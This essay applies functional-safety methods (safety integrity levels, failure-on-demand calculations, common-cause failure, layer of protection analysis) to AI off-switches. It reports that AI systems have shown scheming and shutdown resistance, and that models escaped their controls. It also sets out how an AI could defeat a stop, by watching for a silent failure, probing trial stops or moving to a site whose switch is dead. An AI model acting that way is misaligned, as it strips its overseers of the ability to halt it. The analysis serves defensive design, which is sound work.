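# Functional safety and AI off-switches when the system itself may be the adversary

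## What does a safety integrity level promise about an off-switch?

An AI off-switch is the whole chain of software, equipment and people that stops an AI system when it has begun to do harm or appears about to. A powerful AI system runs across many computers, so, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) put it, there is no single plug to pull. Companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and shut down the computing resources those agents need.

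Factories, railways and chemical plants have long used automatic stops, and functional safety is the engineering discipline that covers them. Engineers in this field rate how likely a protection is to work when needed by giving it a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades in the international standard IEC 61508. AI developers who want to quantify the reliability of an off-switch will be tempted to borrow this method, so it matters what a SIL means and what it assumes.

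### The five steps of a stop

Stopping an AI system takes five steps: notice, decide, command, halt and confirm. If any one of them fails, the stop fails.

Even a perfect power cut-out is useless until somebody or something notices that it is needed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Lieu.

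The next step is to decide whether the alarm is real. OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify an alert, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026). The company also said it was building toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would leave this decision to software.

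The command has to reach every machine that hosts the system, over a working network and with valid credentials. A mechanism then has to halt the system. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes several that companies can already use. Circuit breakers halt an agent automatically when a quantity such as token spending passes a limit, while governance tools revoke an agent's permissions when they detect a policy violation. Finally, the operator has to confirm that nothing is still running, including copies and helper agents on other machines, because sending the command doesn't prove that the system stopped.

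Three things can defeat this chain: a fault, such as a dead sensor, an expired password or a typing error in a script; an outside attacker who blocks or forges the stop command; and the AI system that the operator is trying to stop. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing loss-of-control incidents, cites recent research in which AI systems showed scheming, deception and resistance to shutdown. An "adversary" is anyone or anything that chooses its actions in order to defeat or misuse the off-switch, which includes both the outside attacker and the resisting AI system. The calculations used in functional safety were developed for faults, which involve no such choice.

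### Functional safety in a machine with a blade

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes IEC 61508, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs (IEC, 2004). For example, a heat sensor in the windings of an electric motor provides functional safety by cutting the current before the motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it does not count as functional safety because nothing has to act. An AI off-switch is a form of functional safety, like the heat sensor, while training a model to do no harm in the first place is closer to the insulation. IEC (2004) treats inherent safety through design as a matter of primary importance and functional safety as one method among others.

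The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. A hazard analysis might show that the blade must stop within one second once the cover has risen by 5 mm. Stopping the blade is the safety function, which is what the protective system must do to prevent a particular harm. A separate risk assessment then determines how dependable that action must be, based on how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover. The finished requirement is that when the cover has risen by 5 mm, the motor loses power and the brake engages so that the blade stops within a second, and that this function reaches SIL 2.

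A SIL therefore applies to a stated function. "A SIL 2 off-switch" means little without a specification, for instance that when the monitor flags an agent reaching outside its permitted network, every process belonging to that agent ends within 60 seconds. This is harder to specify for an AI system than for a blade. A sensor can measure whether a blade's cover has risen 5 mm, but "reaching outside its permitted network" must first be defined in terms a sensor can detect. The safe state also needs a definition, since IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the current edition of the standard, notes that some equipment is safe only while something keeps controlling it.

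In the process industries, the protective equipment usually forms a safety instrumented system, separate from the ordinary controls. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) shows a typical layout with pressure sensors on a vessel, a programmable safety controller that applies an if-then rule, and a shutdown valve. IEC's guide counts everything from the sensor to the final actuator as part of the system, including communication links and any critical actions of a human operator. By that definition, the OpenAI engineer with 30 minutes to check an alert is a component of the off-switch, and any SIL for the off-switch would have to include the chance that the engineer gets it wrong.

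### Two kinds of failure

Random hardware failures happen when components wear out, as when a relay sticks or a memory chip degrades. Engineers can't predict when a given relay will fail, but with enough relays in service they can estimate the rate. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, software or procedure. For example, if a stop script holds a list of data centres and somebody forgot to add the newest one, that omission will make the script fail whenever the AI system is running there, and only then. IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, reproduces the definition from the technical report ISO/TR 12489, which distinguishes the two by probability. Systematic failures occur with a probability of 1 whenever certain conditions hold.

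Either kind of failure may stay hidden, because an off-switch is idle nearly all the time and a failed one then looks the same as a working one. Self-diagnosis reveals some dangerous failures within moments. The others, which engineers call dangerous undetected failures, last until a demand (an occasion that calls for the safety function) or a proof test (a periodic test meant to find them). Some failures instead cause a spurious stop, which costs money and can itself cause harm but leaves nobody without protection.

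Redundancy is the usual remedy for random failure. If either of two channels can carry out the whole function, the function survives when one fails. Redundancy does much less against systematic failure, because two copies of a shutdown script that omits a data centre will fail together. Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single event that disables several channels at once.

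### The four levels

For a safety function that has to act less than about once a year, the standard uses the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the function fails when a demand arrives at a random time. For a function that has to act more often or continuously, it uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, lists both sets of ranges on a reference poster.

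| Level | PFD, low demand | Failed stops at that PFD | Dangerous failures per hour, high or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

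Each step up in level cuts the target failure probability by a factor of ten. IEC allows no target failure probability below 0.00001 for a single safety-related system in low demand, because it considers this about the best anyone can achieve with relatively complex equipment such as programmable electronics. Simpler designs may do better. A claim that a single computerised off-switch fails only once in a million demands would fall outside the standard.

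The safety integrity level (SIL) that a function needs depends on the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (PFD). Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives this as PFD = *h*/*d*, where *d* is the rate of demands and *h* is the tolerable rate of harmful events. If a developer expects to need an emergency stop once every two years and will accept one failed stop in 400 years, then *d* is 0.5 a year and *h* is 0.0025 a year. The off-switch therefore needs a PFD of 0.005 or lower, which is in the SIL 2 range. The developer has to supply both figures, and for a new kind of AI system *d* is largely a guess.

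### One channel, worked through

In this example, a single channel has dangerous undetected failures at a rate λ of one per million hours and gets a proof test once a year, so the test interval *T* is 8,760 hours. Mary Ann Lundteigen and Marvin Rausand teach the method below at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and set it out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, where RBD stands for reliability block diagram.

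Just after a test the channel works. From then on the chance that it has silently failed by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which for small values is very nearly λ*t*. The chance climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λ*T* = 0.00876 on the eve of the next test, and then drops back to zero. Since a demand may come at any time in the year, the relevant figure is the average height of that line, which is half its peak:

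PFD ≈ λ*T*/2 = 0.00876 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

This is in the SIL 2 range and just meets the 0.005 requirement from the example above. The channel would fail on about one demand in 230.

Lundteigen and Rausand offer another way to read the result, as the fraction of time the protection is down, which here comes to about 38 hours a year. That figure is an average over rare, long outages. With these figures, an operator would see about 114 clean yearly tests for each one that uncovers a failure, and when a test does uncover one, the channel will on average have been dead for six months without anyone knowing.

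The formula assumes that the proof test finds every hidden failure and that the channel is as good as new afterwards. PR electronics lists proof test coverage among the variables that matter most in the calculation. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90% of hidden failures and the other 10% accumulate until the equipment is replaced after ten years. The average PFD then rises from 0.0044 to about 0.0083, close to the top of the SIL 2 range. This could easily happen to an AI off-switch, for example if the yearly drill halts a test server but leaves the production fleet running.

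The safety integrity level also depends on how often the stop is used. If agents trip it every day, the per-hour column of the table applies. A single channel with one dangerous failure per million hours is then exactly on the boundary of SIL 1, one level lower than before, even though the hardware hasn't changed.

### Two channels and what they share

With an identical second channel, where either one can stop the system, the operator loses protection only when both have failed. If they fail independently, the chance of that at time *t* is (λ*t*)². NTNU's *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics* derives the average over the year as (λ*T*)²/3. (Squaring the single-channel average would give (λ*T*)²/4, which is too low because both channels are most likely to have failed in the same weeks before the test.) The correct average comes to 0.0000256, which on paper puts the pair of SIL 2 channels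 in the SIL 4 range.

Hardly any real pair of channels is that independent. They may draw on one power supply or receive the same faulty update, and the same technician may set both of them wrongly on the same afternoon. The usual correction assigns a share β of all dangerous undetected failures to common causes and treats that share as if it belonged to one extra component on which both channels depend. With β at 5%, the sum has two terms:

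- Independent failures of both channels: ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 = (0.95 × 0.00876)²/3 ≈ 0.000023
- Common-cause failures: βλ*T*/2 = 0.05 × 0.00876 / 2 ≈ 0.000219

Together they give a PFD of about 0.00024, in the SIL 3 range. The 5% of failures that the channels share accounts for nine tenths of that PFD. Lundteigen and Rausand similarly find that common causes contribute about 87% in a system where two of three channels must work, with the same failure rate and test interval but a β of 10%.

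| Arrangement | Independent term | Common-cause term | PFD | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.00438 | none | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| Two channels that share nothing | 0.0000256 | 0 | 0.000026 | SIL 4 |
| Two channels, β = 5% | 0.0000231 | 0.000219 | 0.00024 | SIL 3 |
| Three channels, any one sufficient, β = 5% | 0.0000001 | 0.000219 | 0.00022 | SIL 3 |

As the bottom row shows, a third copy helps little. It removes almost all of the independent term, which was already small, but leaves the common-cause term unchanged. To bring the pair into the SIL 4 range, the designer would have to reduce β below about 1.7% by making the channels different from each other and keeping them separate.

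The result therefore depends on β, which no one can read off a data sheet. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its values and its checklists for each type of equipment on operating experience in the petroleum industry. An AI developer whose two stop paths depend on the same login service would have to find a value for that dependence, and 5% could be far too low.

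Repair can also undo the benefit of redundancy. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of channels with the same failure rate and yearly test, ignore common-cause failures, and assume that a repair takes a month. If the operator takes both channels out of service for the repair and keeps the plant running, repairs add 0.00146 to the PFD. This is more than fifty times the 0.0000256 that comes from hidden failures, and enough to drop the pair from the SIL 4 range to SIL 2. Repairs add only slightly to the PFD if one channel stays in service, and nothing if the plant is shut down during the repair. The equivalent rule for an AI off-switch would be to keep the model shut down while the switch is being repaired.

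### From one channel to the whole chain

The figures so far are for one subsystem. A full safety function usually has three in series (sensors, logic and final elements), and it fails if any of them does. When the subsystems' PFDs are small and their failures are independent, Lundteigen and Rausand add the PFDs to get the figure for the whole function.

The failure probabilities of the five steps of an AI off-switch add up in the same way. If each step were a single channel with a PFD of 0.0044, the chain would have a PFD of about 0.022, which is SIL 1. Duplicating the power cut-out would reduce only one of the five terms. The steps are also unlikely to be equally reliable. If the engineers on duty dismissed one genuine alert in twenty, the deciding step alone would contribute 0.05, and better hardware elsewhere could not lift the chain above SIL 1.

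The noticing step may well be the worst of the five, because developers increasingly give it to another AI model. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the integrity levels that railways require. It notes that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, well short of those targets, and that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. Accuracy and PFD are different quantities, but a monitor that missed one real emergency in a hundred would by itself use up the entire allowance of SIL 2.

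### What a calculation alone cannot earn

A PFD of 0.00024 falls in the SIL 3 range, but that alone does not make the off-switch SIL 3. A SIL also requires evidence on the software and on how people designed and built the system, and the lowest of the three results sets the overall SIL. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Architectural Constraints*, call this the weakest link principle. For example, a product that reaches SIL 2 in two of the three categories but only SIL 1 for software can claim only SIL 1.

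For hardware, the standard limits the level a designer may claim for a given architecture, whatever its calculated PFD. The limits depend on the amount of redundancy, the kind of component, and the share of failures that are either harmless or quickly detected. They prevent a designer from claiming a high level based on one optimistic failure rate. IEC's 2025 draft of the standard's hardware part keeps these limits and adds a requirement to analyse common-cause failures using a list of possible initiating events.

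The formulas in the example have no term for systematic failure. The rate λ represents wear, and it doesn't cover errors such as the data centre missing from the stop script or a specification that overlooks a whole class of emergency. In the introduction to the 2010 edition, IEC writes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The same sentence nevertheless says that if a safety function meets all the requirements of the standard, its makers may consider the target failure measure achieved.

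The requirements that fill the gap are rules for writing the specification, reviewing the design, integrating and validating the parts, controlling changes and maintaining the result. They become stricter as the SIL rises. According to IEC, they are based on experience and judgement from industrial practice. A SIL 3 claim for the two-channel example therefore combines a calculated figure of 0.00024 for random hardware failure with an assurance that the designers worked with the care industry expects at that level. It does not give the total probability that the off-switch will fail when somebody needs it, including failures caused by mistakes.

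Prescribing rules for avoiding design errors, rather than estimating their probability, is reasonable in the industries where the approach began. The rules do catch errors, and an invented probability would be less useful, even though it would look more complete. But inferring a failure rate from compliance with the rules relies on decades of experience with valves, relays and controllers whose designers followed such rules and whose failures other people recorded. A shutdown service that a software team rewrites every few months, for models that change as often, has no comparable history. Even if its makers followed every rule in good faith, that inference would be weaker than it is for a shutdown valve.

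IEC's draft of the standard's third edition sorts AI software into technology classes. The draft applies the standard to class I, and to class II with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft scope mentions only the hardware that runs the software. The final vote on this edition closed on 13 November 2026, when IEC's catalogue still listed it as in development. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to become part of a safety function only in rare cases. They warn that it would need extra phases of work, from preparing the training data to monitoring for drift in operation, which existing functional safety standards do not cover. They present an architecture, adapted from an ISO/IEC report, that surrounds the AI component with a supervisor, limiting logic and a simple backup that can do little more than bring the plant to a safe state.

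A developer who follows this advice, keeps the AI out of the halting step, tests the chain every year and properly separates the two channels has a reasonable basis for a SIL claim about faults. The claim holds when demands are independent of the off-switch's condition and failures are independent of demands. An adversary has no reason to respect either condition. IEC asks designers to consider malevolent action in the hazard analysis but leaves most of the defence against it to other standards.

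## Why does that promise not carry over to an intelligent opponent?

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends on four assumptions:

- Demands arrive independently of failures.
- Redundant channels fail separately, apart from a small common-cause share.
- Failure rates are stable.
- Engineers know the list of failure modes.

Wear in relays and valves fits these assumptions fairly well, but an adversary can deliberately break every one of them. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham say that most engineers program Murphy's computer, named after the law that anything that can go wrong will. Designers of security protocols, they say, have to assume that an opponent controls the network, which may then give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

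### Waiting for a failure

With one hidden failure per million hours and a yearly test, the single channel in the earlier example fails on 0.44% of random demands. That average is the right figure for a motor, because motors don't overheat more often when the heat sensor is broken.

An opponent who can see the channel's state can behave well until the channel fails, and act then. Over ten years, or 87,600 hours, the chance that at least one hidden failure occurs is

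1 − e^(−λ*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.0876) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4%, about 19 times the figure for a random demand. This opponent doesn't have to break anything. An AI agent with read access to maintenance tickets or a monitoring dashboard might see enough to pick its moment, and it could also trigger minor stops and watch which of them work.

| Arrangement | Random demand | Opponent who watches for ten years |
|---|---|---|
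| One channel, yearly test | 0.44% | 8.4% |
| One channel, monthly test | 0.036% | 8.4% |
| Two channels, β = 5%, yearly test | 0.024% | 0.5% |

Testing monthly instead of yearly cuts the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by a factor of twelve, but it doesn't change the chance that an opponent who watches for a failure will get one. The channel fails just as often, and the tests only shorten the average outage from six months to about two weeks. That helps if the opponent is slow to notice or needs time to prepare. A second channel helps more, although a watching opponent is still about 20 times as likely as a random demand to find both channels failed.

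An opponent may also be able to choose where it runs. If a company has 100 data centres, each with its own single channel, there is about a 35% chance that at least one channel is dead on any given day. An AI system that can move its work between sites needs only one site with a dead channel to avoid being switched off.

### Failing together

Section 1 used a common-cause share β of 5% to get the two-channel figure of 0.00024. For software that share can be much higher, even without an adversary. The best-known evidence concerns N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote among the outputs decides the result. For a long time the method was too expensive for most uses, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions now that language models write programs cheaply.

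For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 126. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would most likely have shared none.

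Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, several students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this application. They claim only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

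Random testing hit those 323 inputs about once in 3,000 tries. An opponent who knew one of them could submit it every time. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the equation that makes this precise, using two systems A and B that look for intrusions:

P(both miss) = *Q*<sub>A</sub> × *Q*<sub>B</sub> + covariance

*Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> are system A's and system B's average chances of missing an attack. The covariance is high when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss the same 1%, one in 100 does.

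All of these are averages over some mixture of attacks, and the attacker chooses the mixture. An attacker who has found a blind spot that both monitors share will use only attacks that fall within it, and both monitors will miss every one. The relevant measure is therefore the worst case over all attacks. Two monitors whose blind spots don't overlap would do well even by that measure, which is why Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others.

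AI developers may find it difficult to make a monitor independent of the system it checks if the two are similar models. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two teams from different companies can satisfy every organisational test of independence and still share blind spots, because their models learned from much the same data. He cites two 2026 repetitions of the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents, both of which found substantial common failure, and earlier work by Goel and colleagues, which found that more capable models make more similar errors. He proposes measuring the overlap by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 would mean independence. Nobody has yet measured this across building, defending and testing together, and Ghanem calls that part of his argument a hypothesis.

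With many layers, the difference between independent and correlated failures can be enormous. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance stays at 0.1 and nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven real alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers of defence but warns that such methods are unlikely to be enough on their own because they focus on preventing accidents.

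The value of redundancy depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, any one of which is meant to be sufficient. Fires and broken disks at different sites are nearly independent. Guessing a separate password for each server takes about 13 times the effort of guessing one. But if all the servers run software with the same flaw, an attacker can break into all of them with little more effort than breaking into the first. An attacker might also corrupt one server in a way that misleads the rest, in which case each extra server gives the attacker another way in. An off-switch has the same weakness if any one monitor can cancel an alarm.

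### When a failure rate jumps

A relay's failure rate λ is useful because next year's relays will wear out much like last year's. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make a similar point about software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, where they say that test results predict reliability only if the test inputs are statistically representative of real use. If they are, an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen *t*₀ hours without failure should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

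Security protocols don't follow this rule. Anderson and Needham describe two, each with only a handful of messages, whose serious errors went unnoticed for twelve and seventeen years. By the rule, seventeen years without a failure would give a 17 in 18 chance, or 94%, of an eighteenth. But once somebody has published the attack, anyone who has read it may succeed at the first attempt, so the chance of failure can go from almost nothing to almost certain in a day, without any wear. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) also distinguish the wait for the first successful intrusion from the period after it, when intruders may exploit the hole intensively until somebody fixes it.

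Satellite television used a stop command that resembles an AI off-switch. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent the decoder a message to disable the customer's smartcard. Hackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this message, which they could pick out because the broadcaster had not encrypted it. The command had to pass through equipment that belonged to the person it was meant to stop. In a later attack, somebody extracted a key, possibly from a single card, that could revive other disabled cards. Neither attack depended on the decoders' hardware failure rate. According to Anderson and Needham, attacks of this sort cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

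### Failures missing from the list

Reliability calculations cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. According to the industrial security firm Langner, analysts commonly check that no single component failure can cause an unacceptable accident, then treat simultaneous failures as outside the scope. An attacker therefore has good reason to manipulate several components at once, because the design doesn't account for that case. Langner sells software for this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the logic doesn't depend on who makes it.

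Designers also protect the wrong thing. Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity meter that took tokens bought in a shop. The makers protected the amount of money recorded on the token but not the tariff. People could therefore produce tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour and run a meter on them almost forever, even though every component worked as specified.

Even people who plan for an opponent can wrongly assume that it is outside the system. Needham himself, with Michael Schroeder, had designed the protocol whose flaw took seventeen years to find. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) quotes their assumption that an intruder could copy, alter or forge messages on every communication path, which they defended as the only safe view. But they did not give the intruder an identity within the system, which the later attack requires. In that attack,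 a legitimate user opens a conversation with the attacker, who relays the messages to impersonate that user to someone else. Paulson recalls that Needham was annoyed, because his paper had ruled this out.

An AI agent normally has such an identity. Its operator has issued it credentials, and other programs trust its messages. A designer who assumes the adversary is outside the network would omit this case.

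### Adding an attack term

One way to repair the calculation is to keep the PFD for faults and add a term for attack:

P(stop fails) ≈ PFD + *a*·*q*

Here *a* is the chance that, at the moment of demand, someone or something is trying to defeat the stop, and *q* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. With *a* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, the attack term is 0.05, about 200 times the two-channel PFD of 0.00024, so a third channel would barely change the total.

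| *a* | *q* | Attack term | Total with two channels | Range on the SIL scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 0.00024 | SIL 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0012 | SIL 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.050 | SIL 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | SIL 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | none |

The last column only shows where each number would fall on the SIL scale, since IEC 61508 defines its levels for faults. When *a* is 1, the total stays within the SIL 3 range only if no more than about one attempt in 1,300 succeeds.

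For most industrial protection, *a* is tiny. If a vessel overheats because a cooling valve has stuck, the stuck valve does not make the shutdown system less likely to work. Some demands on an AI off-switch are like this, such as when a job gets into a loop and keeps spending money. But operators need the switch most when the system is misbehaving. A system that is pursuing something its operators would not allow has a reason to keep running, and an outsider who has hijacked a system has a reason to keep it running.

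The relevant figure is therefore the chance that the system resists when a stop is needed, which can be high even if resistance is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system works against its operator on one day in 1,000, and that the operator needs the off-switch on half of those days. On the other days, ordinary bugs make it necessary once in 10,000 days. The operator then needs the switch because of hostile behavior at a rate of 0.0005 times a day and because of bugs at a rate of 0.0001, so *a* is 0.83. The system resists five out of six emergency stops, even though it works against its operator on only 0.1% of days.

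This treats working against the operator as the same as working against the off-switch, but a system could well do the first without the second. Whether current AI systems resist being stopped is an empirical question, and a designer without good evidence on that question has little basis for assuming that *a* is small.

Some security specialists object to assigning probabilities to deliberate acts. In the 2004 paper, Littlewood and Strigini reply that software engineers once heard the same objection about design errors. Even when an attack is deliberate, the defender doesn't know when it will come or whether it will work, and probability is the normal way to express that uncertainty. They concede the numbers may be poor. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, but they consider statistical extrapolation close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. An AI system's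 first serious attempt to avoid shutdown would be closer to the one-off attack.

*a* and *q* are not fixed properties of the equipment either. An opponent who learns that an attack works will try it more often, which raises both together. The formula is best used to compare designs and to find the largest term, which for a well-built off-switch will usually be the attack term.

### Can nature be as bad as an attacker?

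Driscoll (2016) makes a respectable argument that good safety engineering already covers most of the threat from an intelligent opponent. *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, which he wrote from the aerospace and controls company Honeywell for a mailing list of system safety specialists, compares "Murphy" (natural failures) with "Satan" (human threats). When the target is at most one failure in ten million hours, he argues, a designer has to consider events so rare and strange that nature can produce the worst thing a human attacker could. On this argument, a system correctly designed to such a target already covers the security threats that matter for safety. If an attacker can defeat the system, the safety claim was false even if no attacker ever turns up.

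Driscoll allows one exception, for coordinated attacks against independent components. Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow answered that there was at least one more, the attacker who tries repeatedly and plans each attempt to find a weakness. He wrote that accidental faults would have to be very persistent to match such an attacker. Driscoll replied that they certainly can be when target failure rates are so low. In far fewer than ten million hours of hands-on experience, he had seen three-way Byzantine failures, in which faulty parts give conflicting information to different observers, happen several times a minute.

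His experience is a good reason to design for the worst fault that is physically possible. An off-switch that tolerates inconsistent messages from a broken monitor will also tolerate some false messages from a hostile one, which lowers *q* in the formula. But *q* will still be higher than the target failure rate, because an attacker causes the worst faults when they are useful to it, whereas natural faults this severe are rare and their timing doesn't depend on how much harm they would do.

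The argument also holds only if the system meets the target, which almost nobody can show by testing. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a system must run for ten million hours without failure, or about 1,140 years, to have even odds of surviving another ten million. Computers can now simulate very long tests, but *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that the main doubt is then whether the simulation is accurate. Littlewood and Strigini see no single numerical limit that applies to all systems. They also call it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still haven't agreed on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about a system's reliability. Driscoll's argument doesn't apply to the many off-switches that would have far more modest targets.

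Peter Ladkin, whose post prompted Driscoll's thread, raised a different difficulty. Even a perfect, uncompromised safety function can be insufficient, because an intruder changes the risk it has to deal with. In the earlier example, the developer expects one emergency every two years, so an off-switch with a PFD of 0.005 should fail once in 400 years. An intruder who provokes an emergency every year shortens that interval to 200 years without touching the off-switch.

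An opponent who disables two independent stop paths is carrying out a coordinated attack, which falls under Driscoll's exception. Redundancy is valuable because independent components rarely fail together by chance, so the exception removes most of the credit that the two-channel calculation gave it.

### Putting attack and failure into one calculation

Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable a shutdown system must be. For each event that could start an accident, they multiply its yearly frequency by the failure probability of every layer that might stop it, then add up the results and compare the total with a tolerable rate. Multiplying is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) notes that this assumption does not hold when a data link joins the plant's ordinary control system to its safety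 system, because an attacker who has taken over the control system can use the link to reach the safety system.

Their version adds five inputs to the usual ones:

- the yearly rate of successful cyber attacks
- the chance that a direct attack compromises the control system
- the chance that a direct attack compromises the safety system
- the chance that an attacker in the control system gets through to the safety system
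- the chance that an attacker in the safety system gets through to the control system

Researchers added attacks to a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) of a simulated chemical reactor at Qatar University. The target was no more than one overflow in a million years. Ordinary LOPA requires the safety system to reduce the risk by a factor of 113, equivalent to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.0088. The researchers then assumed a 0.3% chance that a direct attack on the safety system succeeds and a 4.3% chance that an attacker reaches it through the control system. The required factor rose to 500, or a PFD of 0.002. Both PFDs are within the SIL 2 range, but a safety system built to the first would fall far short of the overflow target.

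Better hardware can compensate only up to a point. In the reactor example, if a direct attack on the safety system has more than about a 0.67% chance of success, no safety system can meet the target, even one whose hardware never fails. Close to that limit, a change of 0.001 in the probability of a direct attack moves the required factor by about 80%, compared with about 15% when attack probabilities are small.

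That sensitivity is a problem because the inputs are so uncertain. Tantawy and colleagues drew a tree of the steps an attacker would need and gave each step a probability, such as 0.1 for gaining full access to the controller and 0.5 for knowing the communication protocol. They based these probabilities on their own penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities, but present them as illustrations because no agreed data exist. They suggest estimating the rate of insider attacks from the number of employees with access and their working hours. They accept that nobody can accurately estimate the rate of attacks from outside, and recommend checking how much the result depends on it.

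The model also assumes some independence that an intelligent opponent would break. It treats hardware failures and successful attacks as unrelated, so it doesn't cover an attacker who waits for a hardware failure. It also treats the remaining layers as independent of the attack. In the reactor example, these layers include an operator who closes a valve by hand, and an attacker who also deceives the operator would be more likely to succeed than the model calculates.

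With an AI off-switch, the AI system takes the place of the control system. In the reactor example, the chance that an attacker controls the control system is 3.3%, and the attacker's chance of getting from there to the safety system can be as high as 13% before the target becomes unreachable. If the AI system is the adversary, the 3.3% becomes 100%. The 13% limit then falls to about 0.4%, with every other number in the equations unchanged.

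## How do safety standards and stop laws treat deliberate attack?

Committees that write functional safety standards have known about attackers for years. They tell safety engineers to look for the threat but leave most of the defence to security engineers, who follow separate standards. Laws on stopping AI are newer and less extensive. A few require a company to have some way of halting its system, but none in force requires anyone to show that the halt works when the system tries to prevent it.

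### What IEC 61508 makes binding

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still the current one. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* (Ladkin) sets out its clauses relevant to attack. The main one, 7.4.2.3, applies to the hazard analysis, the early stage at which designers list what could go wrong. The list must include any reasonably foreseeable "malevolent or unauthorised action". If designers find a foreseeable security threat, they should analyse it, then analyse the system's vulnerabilities and specify security requirements under clause 7.5.2.2. The standard refers them for guidance on both steps to IEC 62443, a series on industrial control system security that grades protection by the kind of attacker it must withstand.

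In IEC's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A designer must therefore consider whether an attack is foreseeable, but the threat and vulnerability analyses are only recommended, and no clause requires a countermeasure. Part 1 leaves security policies and services out of the standard's scope. Part 2, on hardware and systems, doesn't mention security. Part 3, on software, requires a component's supplier to describe security measures in the safety manual only if it has taken any.

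The third edition keeps this arrangement. Its binding requirements on malevolent action go no further than the hazard and risk analysis, and for everything else IEC again points to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. IEC registered the final text of Part 2 on 29 May 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the new edition's expected publication date.

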